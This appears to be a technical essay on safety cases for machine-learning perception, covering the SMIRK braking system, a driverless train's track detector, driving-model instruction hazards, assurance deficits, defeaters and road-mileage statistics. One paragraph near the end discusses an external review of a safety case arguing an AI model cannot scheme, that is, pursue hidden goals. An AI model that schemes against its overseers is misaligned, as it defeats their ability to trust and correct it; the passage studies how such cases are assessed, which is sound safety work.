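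SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor must classify that part of the image as similar to the training data, and a few rules check that the detection is physically plausible. SMIRK brakes only if every check passes, and it then brakes at full force.

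Borg and colleagues deliberately limited the ODD to single-lane country roads between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

They identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. From these hazards they derived requirements that include the following:

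- correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 metres;
- missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres;
- at most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 metres;
- no more than one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences.

The last requirement sensibly addresses consecutive misses, which recall does not measure. The basis for the numbers is weaker. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other requirements from earlier research. They checked the 93% in a feasibility study and later in system tests, but they give no calculation like ISCaP's to connect it to an acceptable collision rate.

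The simulator supplied all the images and labelled them automatically. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, crossed the road in another 100 scenarios to test for ghost braking. The developers trained the network on images of two men and a woman. They kept images of a child, another woman and a male road worker for the verification data, which engineers from a different company used to test the finished model.

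Separating the figures made the test harder and more informative than a random split would have. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people, and more frames of the same three would reveal very little about how SMIRK responds to anyone else.

### What the monitor changed

The table compares SMIRK's verification results with and without the OOD monitor.

| Measurement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
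|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without SMIRK's monitor, the network produced too many false detections. The monitor solved this problem and rejected every simple shape in the tests. But the car does not brake for objects the monitor rejects, so whenever the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian the network had detected, the system misses that pedestrian. Within 50 metres, misses rose almost 18-fold, from 165 to 2,927.

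SMIRK still met the 7% limit, which was loose enough to absorb the increase. The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying, because 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the road worker, compared with 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The monitor was meant to stop the car from braking for cones, but it also rejected many detections of the road worker, whose job involves standing in the road. This is probably because none of the three people in the training data wore work clothes.

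The effect in operation could be worse than these figures suggest, because once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The road worker's miss rate was 3.8% per image across all distances, but the more relevant figure under this policy is the share of his 616 scenarios with at least one rejection, which can't be calculated from a count of images.

The limit for consecutive images also differs between the written requirement and the verification tests. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the tests allowed 3%. SMIRK's result with the monitor was 2.3%, which passes the test but fails the written requirement. The verification nevertheless concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. A GSN diagram would look the same with either limit, so reviewers have to compare the numbers in the underlying requirements and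 tests.

Accepting more missed pedestrians to reduce ghost braking could still be reasonable in a system that assists an attentive driver. A driverless car has no driver to brake if the system misses the road worker, so developers who reused SMIRK's argument there would have to revisit the hazard analysis as well as the test results.

### System tests and acknowledged limits

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, which they selected from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared together at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced its speed. Both collisions counted as passes because the safety requirement was to start braking when a collision was imminent.

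SMIRK also passed when the testers repeated the scenarios with small random variations. Even if these 50 runs had been a random sample of real encounters, they would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Four of the original 25 scenarios included the road worker, and none exposed the monitor's difficulty with him.

Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK in its ODD, but they acknowledge that they have not systematically examined how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle. They also note that only scripted objects appear in the simulator, so the network never encountered the variety of signs, bushes and shadows that might resemble a person. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the simple shapes had a cruder one, which may have affected the system tests.

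Borg and colleagues also recorded weaknesses inside the ODD. The network alone missed 16% of pedestrians partly cut off by the edge of the image, and the network with the monitor missed 22%. The monitor could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The case convincingly demonstrates how to organise and publish the evidence, but it is much less convincing as evidence about braking on a real country road.

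### From a list of concerns to pass-or-fail requirements

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) starts from known weaknesses. An AI safety concern is an underlying issue specific to AI that may harm system safety, such as inaccurate labels or poor robustness. The paper notes that AMLAS is generic and assumes no particular shortcomings of AI. The paper's method is meant to specify these shortcomings.

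A team of AI, safety and domain experts first selects the concerns that apply to the system. The team then breaks each concern into narrower goals and writes a verifiable requirement for each goal. Developers use metrics to check whether the component meets each requirement. If it fails one, they apply mitigation measures and check again until it passes.

The results go into a table that links each concern to a stage of the AI life cycle, a goal, a verifiable requirement, and a metric or mitigation measure. Engineers can filter the table to see, for example, everything that needs attention during data collection. They can also easily spot concerns that have no metric or mitigation measure.

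Not every requirement needs a numerical metric. If the concern is that developers chose an unsuitable model, the requirement might be that a certain number of independent experts have approved the reasons for the choice. This gives a clear pass or fail, although the experts may be wrong.

### The driverless train's track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the method with a driverless regional train from the German research project safe.trAIn. They examine one component, a network that labels each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Its main metric is mean IoU.

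Schnitzer and colleagues first address inaccurate labels. For example, one person might mark only the metal rails, while another marks the whole track bed. Networks can often tolerate random labelling errors, but they may learn systematic ones. The researchers therefore require written guidelines, a knowledge test for labellers, manual checks of a set percentage of the labels, and software that flags suspicious labels so that someone can correct or remove them.

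To measure the effect of label errors, the developers train one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones. The difference between their scores on accurately labelled test images must stay below a limit. The result applies to the final detector only if that detector has the same training setup. The corrupted labels also need to resemble real errors. Developers who shift labels at random will learn little about what happens when all the labellers misunderstand the guidelines in the same way.

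Synthetic images raise a different concern. Accidents and obstacles on the track are rare, so developers may have to generate images of them, and a network that works well on generated images may not work on real ones. One requirement limits the difference in performance:

$$\big|PI(D_{real})-PI(D_{synth})\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $PI$ is the performance indicator (such as mean IoU), $D_{real}$ and $D_{synth}$ are the sets of real and synthetic images, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the team will accept. If the mean IoU is 0.85 on real images and 0.88 on synthetic ones, the detector passes when $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and fails when it is 0.02.

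Schnitzer and colleagues consider similar scores on real and synthetic images insufficient because they depend heavily on which images the developers compare. They also require the network's internal activations to follow similar distributions for both kinds of image. This check could reveal that the network processes the two kinds differently even when it scores equally well on both. But developers would still have to show that the activation differences they measure are the ones that lead to errors.

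For robustness, the team sets aside deliberate attacks on the grounds that its risk analysis found them very unlikely, and requires experts to approve that reasoning. It then lists natural disturbances: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or droplets on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes to the image. The detector must meet a minimum score for each condition $i$:

$$PI(D_i)\ge v_i\quad\text{for every listed condition }i$$

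$D_i$ is a set of images that represents the condition, and $v_i$ is the threshold for that condition. A team might require a mean IoU of 0.80 in light rain and 0.70 in heavy rain, where the train would travel more slowly. Real images of every condition are scarce, so the developers alter ordinary ones, for example by changing brightness and contrast. The robustness result therefore depends on showing that the altered images resemble real conditions.

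Schnitzer and colleagues leave all the thresholds to a team with expertise in AI, safety and railways. They warn that a fixed limit for each metric could create false confidence, and want the team to discuss the evidence and document why it is adequate. They do not claim that their example metrics are enough to show that the three concerns are absent. They also say that addressing every concern would not produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

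### Does a completed table make the component safe?

Suppose the team has met every requirement in its table. It would be tempting to conclude that since every listed concern is absent, the component is safe enough. Schnitzer and colleagues avoid this conclusion and regard their method as one part of a wider safety case. The conclusion would follow only if five further premises were true:

1. The list contains every concern that matters.
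2. Each requirement captures its concern.
3. The thresholds are strict enough.
4. The concerns do not interact.
5. Results for the component carry over to the whole system.

Nobody can prove that a list of concerns is complete. Schnitzer and colleagues start with concerns from earlier publications and expect users to add new ones. They acknowledge the same problem with the list of disturbances, so they also require a search for unknown conditions that make the detector worse. A search that finds nothing is some evidence that the list is complete, but how strong depends on how hard and how widely the team looked. A list drawn from many past projects protects well against repeating known mistakes, but less well when the technology is new.

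Meeting a requirement can also leave the underlying concern unaddressed. A detector with a mean IoU of 0.40 on both real and synthetic images would meet the limit on the difference between the two, however poor its performance. Checking a set percentage of labels measures how much work the reviewers did, but a reviewer who has misunderstood the guidelines will approve labels that contain the same mistake.

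Mean IoU can be high even when a detector misses distant track. Suppose 95% of the track's pixels in an image belong to the stretch close to the train and 5% to the distant stretch. A detector that marks the near stretch perfectly and misses the distant one entirely has an IoU of 0.95. Yet the train may only be able to stop in time for an obstacle on the distant stretch. If the team notices this problem, it could correct it by setting a separate requirement for distant track.

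Fixing thresholds in advance prevents a team from choosing a limit that its detector already meets, but the limit can still be wrong. In artificial fog, the railway detector that Sahu and Carlan tested would pass a mean IoU threshold of 40% but fail one of 50%. Schnitzer and colleagues ask teams to consider how likely and how severe each condition is, but provide no calculation and name the choice of thresholds as a subject for future research. Expert agreement can exclude an absurd limit, but to show that 50% is safe and 40% is not, the team would need evidence about what the train does when the detector gets the track wrong.

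The fourth premise fails whenever two harmless-looking weaknesses combine. Suppose a pedestrian detector must find 90% of people in rain and 90% at night. It finds 93% of people on rainy days and on dry nights, but only 50% on rainy nights. If 5% of the people in each test set are out on a rainy night, its recall in both tests is

$$0.95\times0.93+0.05\times0.50\approx0.909$$

The detector passes both tests, although it misses half the people on a rainy night. A requirement for the combination would expose this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Mitigations also interact. SMIRK's monitor reduced false detections but caused many more missed pedestrians, so developers who add a mitigation for one concern should recheck the requirements they have already met.

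The last premise connects the track detector's performance to the train's. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate safety objective. A failure on demand means that the system does not perform its safety function when it is needed, for example when someone is on the track. Engineers cannot determine from a mean IoU of 0.85 whether the train would meet that objective.

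Thomas and Conrad expect an individual learned component to reach only a low level of safety integrity, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses. They recommend adding redundancy and plausibility checks, for example against maps. The safe.trAIn project therefore uses the list of concerns to guide a broader argument that also covers redundancy, testing, the causes of the system's behaviour and monitoring in service.

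It is also unclear how well the complete system has to perform. Thomas and Conrad cite research in which train drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. The system could be required to match human drivers, in which case it could still hit most obstacles, or to meet a much stricter objective than any driver could. The team has to set this requirement before it can derive a defensible threshold for the track detector.

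A completed table supports the more modest claim that the developers looked for a documented set of weaknesses and found none that exceeded the limits they had set. It also gives critics specific limits to challenge.

### Where each method leaves its gaps

Many of the gaps in an AMLAS argument are in the justifications. Stage 3 requires sufficient data and stage 5 requires sufficient tests, and the developers have to explain what makes them sufficient. The whole argument also assumes that the safety requirements from the wider system are correct. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't know how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, justify the data criteria in terms of safety, or monitor whether the evidence remains valid in service.

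The Landscape leaves gaps in different places. A concern may be missing from the table, a threshold may be too lenient, or the link to system safety may be absent. Missing concerns are hard to find because they have no row in the table, whereas a missing measure is easily seen as an empty cell.

SMIRK's road worker illustrates the difference. The AMLAS verification results included a breakdown by type of pedestrian, so the evidence was available, but the pass-or-fail limit applied to all pedestrians together. The developers would have had to address the problem if a Landscape table had limited how often the monitor may reject each type of pedestrian, though someone would first have had to think of including that limit.

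Developers can combine the methods by using AMLAS to organise the work and the list of concerns to check each stage. Label errors and synthetic images belong mainly in stage 3, while robustness belongs in stages 2 and 5. The combined argument would have fewer omissions, but it would still need a calculation or field evidence to connect its metrics to harm.

Existing driving software may still be far from meeting safety requirements. In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024) assessed the design of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They identified 58 safety requirements and found that the design met 38 but failed most of those specific to machine learning. A design assessment can show that a monitor is included, for instance, without showing that it works, so the 38 met requirements may overstate the safety of the finished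 vehicle.

### A driving model that takes instructions

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images and plain-language instructions, produces driving actions, and can explain in words what it is doing. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional learned components such as image classifiers, so such models are largely outside its scope. SimLingo may have no separate pedestrian detector whose recall the developers could measure.

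Instructions also create new hazards, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa et al., 2026) proposes a method for arguing that such a car handles instructions safely, and uses it to build a safety case for SimLingo. The paper examines what a dangerous instruction could cause in each of nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection.

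They extend the usual hazard analysis to include safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless and might stop in a hazardous place, even though it would never obey a dangerous instruction. Their safety case therefore has one reusable argument for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. The two claims constrain each other, much as the limits on missed pedestrians and ghost braking do in SMIRK.

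Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the circumstances. "Turn left" can be safe now and dangerous two seconds later, when a cyclist arrives. Yu and colleagues recognise this and conclude that someone has to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous. The labellers face the semantic gap again, because they cannot write down every circumstance that would change a label.

The evidence for SimLingo comes from the CARLA simulator, where surrounding vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly and the model uses a camera. In the last part of Yu and colleagues' procedure, the safety engineer searches the system's documents for suitable evidence for each lowest-level claim. The procedure does not specify how strong that evidence must be or require a search for evidence against the claim, so an engineer could complete the diagram with a few successful demonstrations.

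A quantitative claim would require far more evidence. By the same calculation as for rare braking failures, SimLingo would have to reject about 3,000 dangerous instructions in a row to show that it obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000, and about 27,000 in total to show this separately for each of the nine driving situations. Passengers will probably give ambiguous instructions very often, but Yu and colleagues leave these to future work, along with deliberately deceptive instructions and how the model should handle uncertainty.

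## How open gaps are written into a safety case

A safety case can look just as complete when no one has searched for missing evidence, so engineers record each gap beside the claims it weakens. Terminology varies by author, and the table gives one consistent set of terms.

| Term | Meaning | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A statement the argument depends on but does not support | The street lights in the ODD are working |
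| Limitation | A known boundary on what the system can do or the evidence covers | The developers never trained the detector for snow, so the ODD excludes it |
| Undeveloped claim | A claim that nobody has yet backed with argument or evidence (in GSN, a rectangle with a small diamond beneath it) | "The detector finds wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot" |
| Assurance deficit | A specific, identified piece of missing knowledge that weakens the argument | Nobody knows what collision rate goes with a recall of 95% |
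| Defeater | A stated reason why a claim, inference or item of evidence might be wrong | "Recall can be 95% even if the detector loses one woman for five seconds" |
| Residual doubt | What remains unknown about whether the argument is right | After a trial in two towns, nobody knows whether the result holds in a third |
| Residual risk | The harm still expected after mitigation | One injured pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, even if every claim is true |

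An assurance deficit is an unanswered question about a safety claim, and a defeater is a possible answer that would count against the claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, describes deficits as blind spots where evidence against a claim may exist. For example, the claim that a program always returns a value has a deficit if nobody has checked the program for infinite loops. The check might find none, or it might find one, which would be a defeater.

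Residual risk can be low while residual doubt is high, as when developers expect one injury per 100 million kilometres but have little reason to trust that number. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors use "residual risk" for a defeater that the developers have decided to accept, which would fall under residual doubt in the table.

### Why an unvalidated metric is not an assumption

Suppose the developers write "Recall tracks the collision rate" as an assumption in an oval beside the detector's main claim. The 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues define an assumption as a claim that authors assert as true without justification. A reader who follows the lines from the test results up to the main claim will therefore find no break.

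Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking assurance cases, marks each claim as true, false or unsupported. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how these values pass up to the main claim. If the developers enter "recall tracks the collision rate" as an assumption, it counts as true, and the main claim is true if everything else is. If they enter the same sentence as an undeveloped claim, it and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The result is the same if a reviewer attaches the defeater "recall may not track the collision rate" and nobody answers it. Only the first version looks like a finished safety case, although the developers know equally little in all three.

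Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification for each assumption, so a careful reviewer could still object if the link between recall and collisions were listed as one. It would be better not to depend on the reviewer for this. Assumptions are the right place for conditions that someone else maintains, such as working street lights, but the safety case itself has to establish the link between recall and collisions.

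### Confidence arguments at assurance claim points

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed splitting the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls hazards, and a separate confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. They found that authors who mix the two tend to write long, rambling arguments, adding material "just in case" and leaving out steps that matter.

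Assurance claim points connect the two arguments. Each is a small black rectangle on a line of the GSN diagram, with its own piece of confidence argument. The four-box diagram for the pedestrian detector has three lines, so it needs three of them:

- on the line to the oval, a context point: do the test images resemble the streets on which the car will drive?
- on the line between the two rectangles, an inference point: is finding 95% of pedestrians within 40 metres enough for the car to brake in time?
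- on the line to the circle, an evidence point: do the results on 20,000 images show that the detector finds 95%?

The assurance gap has two parts. Doubt about whether the sample represents the ODD belongs at the context point, and doubt about whether recall matches the safety guarantee belongs at the inference point. More test images of the same kind would reduce doubt only at the evidence point.

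At each point, the developers have to show that the assertion has grounds, that they have identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. For evidence, they do this twice, once to show that it is trustworthy and once to show that it is appropriate. Evidence is untrustworthy if the test used the wrong software version, and even an accurate test is inappropriate if it measures an irrelevant property. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. This is a particular danger with an unvalidated metric, because the developers can write many pages about labelling and version control without explaining why recall matters.

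Their template accepts a deficit if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the argument hardly depends on it. In their insulin pump example, the deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. They accept it because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a wrong design.

The detector's inference point fails on both grounds. Detectors can lose one person for many frames in a row, so contrary evidence is quite likely to exist, and the main claim depends entirely on the inference. A lack of reported collisions would not help if the car has hardly driven.

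The developers can respond by changing the design, such as by adding a radar, restricting operation by lowering the speed limit, changing the argument by adding a claim about consecutive misses, or collecting more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can remove every deficit, and want developers to match their effort on each one to its risk. They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. For instance, camera and radar tests that use the same faulty labels would both be misleading.

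### Counting the doubts removed

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, go further and treat a successful test as meaningless until someone says which doubt it removes. This approach later became known as eliminative argumentation. The authors of a case list the defeaters of each claim, break them into more specific ones, and then look for evidence that eliminates them. They distinguish three kinds:

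- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a trial.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example because the developers tested an older version of the detector.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. All the evidence may be correct, but the test images may contain too few rainy nights to support the conclusion.

Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguities, and the logs of user trials showed no errors. They raise six specific doubts about this evidence and treat four as eliminated, which they write as 4|6. Error-free logs do not eliminate the other two, which are that the trial users may have been atypical and that the conditions of use may have been atypical.

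The count can mislead because it depends on how the analyst divides the doubts. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, cites an example from Goodenough and colleagues' own earlier work in which the same claim and evidence score either 1|2 or 3|4. The count also gives every doubt equal weight, although some matter much more than others. Graydon compares the possibility that someone tested the wrong software with the possibility that random memory errors altered the test report unnoticed. The detector's developers could therefore score 9|10 by eliminating nine doubts about file formats and leaving only the doubt about whether recall tracks collisions.

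The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work inspired the count, had avoided this problem by ranking tests in order of importance and making each include all the earlier ones. His scores were ranks, which nobody can meaningfully add. Only success in a new kind of circumstance could raise a rank, so repeating a test had no effect. Graydon concludes that the simpler count might still be useful, but that nobody had shown this empirically. Goodenough and colleagues say they are mainly interested in which doubts remain, and the list of those doubts is the part worth keeping.

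### Searching for defeaters in Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide the use of evidence into two steps. The first supports a claim about something measured, such as "the detector found 95% of the pedestrians in 20,000 images". The second moves from that claim to one about something useful, such as "the car will brake in time", and the safety case must include a written justification for this step. To judge the step, they ask how probable the evidence would be if the useful claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Recall is weak evidence by this standard, since detectors A and B in the earlier example had the same recall but posed very different dangers.

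Anyone who doubts a step in the argument can attach a defeater to it, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The claim and any others that depend on it then become unsupported. The developers investigate and record their findings in a small argument below the defeater. If they refute the defeater, the main argument stands. If they confirm it, they have to change the argument and possibly the car. They may also accept it as a residual doubt, but only if they justify in writing why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact.

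*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts such doubts into four categories by where they arise. Three, taken from Bloomfield and Rushby, cover the logic of the argument, the quality of the evidence, and reasoning that is valid but unsound in the context of use. The paper adds a fourth for conditions outside the developers' control. The arrival of electric scooters in the detector's ODD would fall into the fourth category, which the paper suggests managing in part by monitoring the safety case in operation.

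Assurance 2.0 requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the developers have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby say this takes near-complete understanding of how the system works, and they write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands the detector's weights that well. An honest Assurance 2.0 case would therefore probably leave "the detector finds pedestrians well enough" unsupported, and the developers would have to argue for a narrower claim, such as safe operation at low speed with a radar. That seems better than using a weaker standard that the original claim could meet.

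### Challenges in a GSN diagram

GSN has a dialectic extension for recording objections in the diagram itself. A dotted arrow runs from each challenge to the box or connecting line it disputes. A reviewer could point the challenge "95% may not be enough" at the detector's upper line without disputing either of the claims it connects. Other people can dispute the challenge in the same way, and a cross marks any element that the authors consider defeated.

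Bloomfield and colleagues point out that GSN has no "unsupported" value and that experts decide informally how far a challenge affects the claims above it. This gives engineers more freedom, but the top claim in a diagram can look unaffected even when a challenge near the bottom is unanswered.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the extension in a procedure for writing the whole case. After adding each level of claims, the authors must stop and look for significant challenges before they continue. He illustrates the five possible responses with an infusion pump:

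- Patients might modify the pump. Tests show that it is tamper-proof, so the authors rebut the challenge.
- The design document might not match the manufactured pump. The authors add a confidence argument about how engineers wrote and checked it.
- Users might ignore the instructions. The authors add an operational argument, supported by training records and audits once the pump is in use.
- The list of hazards might be incomplete. Besides a confidence argument, the authors require monitoring, so that users report new hazards.
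- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the list omits. The authors change the list and add a claim about this hazard.

Hawkins recommends keeping the answered challenges in a separate view that readers can switch on. Otherwise a later team may remove a speed limit from the safety case without knowing which challenge it answered.

### A gap record for the OOD monitor

The notations don't specify how much to write about each gap. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. These include who found it and how, which part of the system it affects, how severe it is, the limits of any mitigation, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a new assessment. The following record applies the most important criteria to the pedestrian detector's out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, using invented figures.

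| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | In at least 20% of the detector's dangerous misses, the monitor warns early enough for the car to stop. |
| What is unknown | How many dangerous misses occur on images that the monitor flags, and how early the warnings come. |
| Why it matters | The detector has 1 dangerous miss per 10,000 km, and the hazard analysis allows 0.8. If the monitor doesn't help, the car exceeds the limit by a quarter. |
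| Evidence held | The monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar images in a public benchmark. In shadow operation it flagged an estimated 21% of missed pedestrians (95% interval 5% to 92%), but nobody checked the timing. |
| Compensating restriction | The car drives at no more than 30 km/h instead of 50, and the hazard analysis counts no benefit from the monitor. |
| Owner | The perception safety lead, by name, who can block a release and does not report to the project manager. |
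| Closing test | Collect 220 independent dangerous misses in shadow operation, using a reference LiDAR and human reviewers who cannot see the monitor's alarms. The gap closes if the monitor warned in time in at least 55. |
| Observation that withdraws the claim | The monitor warned in time in 5 or fewer of the first 50 dangerous misses. |
| Reopen if | The camera, the network, the monitor's threshold or the ODD changes. |

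The closing test requires timely warnings in 55 of 220 dangerous misses, or 25%, to allow for chance. A monitor with a true rate of only 20% would pass less than one time in 20, while one with a true rate of 27% would pass about three times in four. At one dangerous miss per 10,000 km, the test takes about 2.2 million km of driving, so the developers may decide to drop the claim instead. The withdrawal rule, which applies if there are five or fewer timely warnings in 50 dangerous misses, could let them avoid most of that distance. A monitor with a true rate of 20% would trigger the rule less than one time in 20.

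The speed restriction is also an unvalidated mitigation until the developers have evidence that it works. By the earlier braking formula, stopping for a pedestrian 14 metres ahead takes about 3 m/s² at 30 km/h, compared with 10 m/s² at 50 km/h. The lower speed helps when the detector finds a pedestrian late, but if it never finds her, the car still hits her, though more slowly. The developers should replay their recorded misses at 30 km/h and check that at least a fifth are no longer dangerous.

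A complete record would also include who raised the gap, the software version, and any replies that reviewers rejected. Gohar and colleagues think rejected arguments are as informative as accepted ones, because without them an auditor can't tell what the reviewers considered.

### Biased authors, routine lists and unknown gaps

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, in which authors look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how BlackBerry QNX, a software supplier, responds to this problem by asking the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe and to record every doubt, so that her bias helps her find problems. This is the company's account of its own practice, not a controlled comparison. An engineer who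 knows the release date might still choose doubts that she can easily remove.

Outside reviewers can be influenced by the safety case they are reading. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore suggests that reviewers judge the residual risk themselves before they read the developer's assessment. The case it discusses argues that an AI model is unable to scheme, or pursue hidden goals of its own. The developers had identified important defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. They concluded that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case with unmitigated defeaters.

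Filling in gap records can also become a routine task. The inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft dismissed its safety case as essentially a "paperwork" exercise, and a gap list could become the same. Hawkins advises authors to concentrate on challenges that could seriously threaten the case, since a long list of trivial ones can hide the important ones. The consequences of leaving a gap open probably matter more than the length of the list. The monitor's record lowers the permitted speed by 20 km/h until the developers close it, which gives them a reason to run the test. A manager could also count how many gaps the team closed by testing and how many it accepted. If it accepted nearly all of them, the list is probably not influencing the design.

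These proposals offer little evidence that the methods improve safety. Hawkins leaves validation on larger systems and by independent authors to future work. Gohar and colleagues show with two case studies that engineers can apply the cards, but have yet to run user studies. The main argument for recording gaps is that people cannot test, assign or challenge a gap that is not written down.

The hardest objection is that people can't list a gap nobody has thought of. The 2011 insulin pump example includes electric shock among its hazards, but Hawkins's 2025 pump example omits it, even after a round of challenges added allergic reactions. Both examples are simplified, so the omission proves little about real projects, but it shows how a search can find one missing hazard and overlook another that was already in print.

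Developers can search more widely for defeaters by studying earlier products and inviting outsiders. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. Developers can also attach a defeater to the list itself, as Goodenough and colleagues do with the possibility that the keypad has design errors nobody identified. This records that the list may be incomplete but doesn't identify what is missing.

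Once the car is collecting data, the developers can estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose reviewers sort 200 independent misses by cause and find 12 causes that occurred exactly once. By a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the probability that the next miss will have a cause not yet seen is about

$$\frac{12}{200}=6\%$$

If that share stays high as the misses accumulate, the developers are still discovering new ways for the detector to fail and have little reason to treat their list as complete. The estimate covers only misses that somebody notices, in conditions the car has already driven in.

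## Calculating confidence from incomplete evidence

Developers who have recorded the gaps in a safety case may also want to calculate how much to trust the rest of it. The simplest method is to count collisions on the road, without using the detector's metrics.

### Kilometres without a collision

Suppose the developers have to show that the car has fewer than one collision per $N$ kilometres. If every kilometre carries the same small, independent chance of a collision, a car with exactly one collision per $N$ kilometres would complete $n$ kilometres without any with probability

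$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n\approx e^{-n/N}$$

The developers drive far enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

$$e^{-n/N}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=N\ln 20\approx 3N$$

To show that it meets a limit of one collision per 3.85 million km, a car must drive about 11.6 million km without a collision. A single collision raises the requirement to about 18.3 million km. Even a car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing 11.6 million km without a collision.

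The 95% means that a car at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, which is different from a 95% probability that this car is below the limit.

These assumptions are hard to meet. Kilometres are not independent if the whole fleet passes the same badly lit crossing every evening. If the test drivers avoid school hours, the result doesn't apply to school hours. A safety driver who takes over in time prevents collisions that the developers want to count. The developers also have to set the distance in advance, because a team that restarts its count after every collision will eventually complete a collision-free run with almost any car.

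A model update can void the result. Retraining changes millions of weights, and the new detector may miss people whom the old one found, even if its average recall is higher. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, needs about 19 months to cover 11.6 million km. If the developers release a new model every three months, no version completes the test. To count the kilometres driven by earlier versions, they need evidence that the new version is no more dangerous, and in practice much of that evidence is offline metrics such as recall.

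### Starting from a defensible belief

Bayesian inference lets developers combine evidence from road driving with what they already know. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible collision rate, and update it as the kilometres accumulate. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, so assessors using conservative Bayesian inference state only one or two beliefs that they can defend and calculate with the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

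Suppose the assessors believe with probability $\theta$ that the collision rate is at most $\varepsilon$, which is a tenth of the limit $p^*$. The least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ at $\varepsilon$ itself and the rest just above $p^*$, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. After $n$ kilometres without a collision,

$$\Pr(\text{rate}\le p^*)\;\ge\;\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-n(p^*-\varepsilon)}}$$

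With the limit of one collision per 3.85 million km and $\theta=80\%$, this probability reaches 95% after 6.7 million km. It takes 3.2 million km with $\theta=90\%$ and 12.6 million km with $\theta=50\%$.

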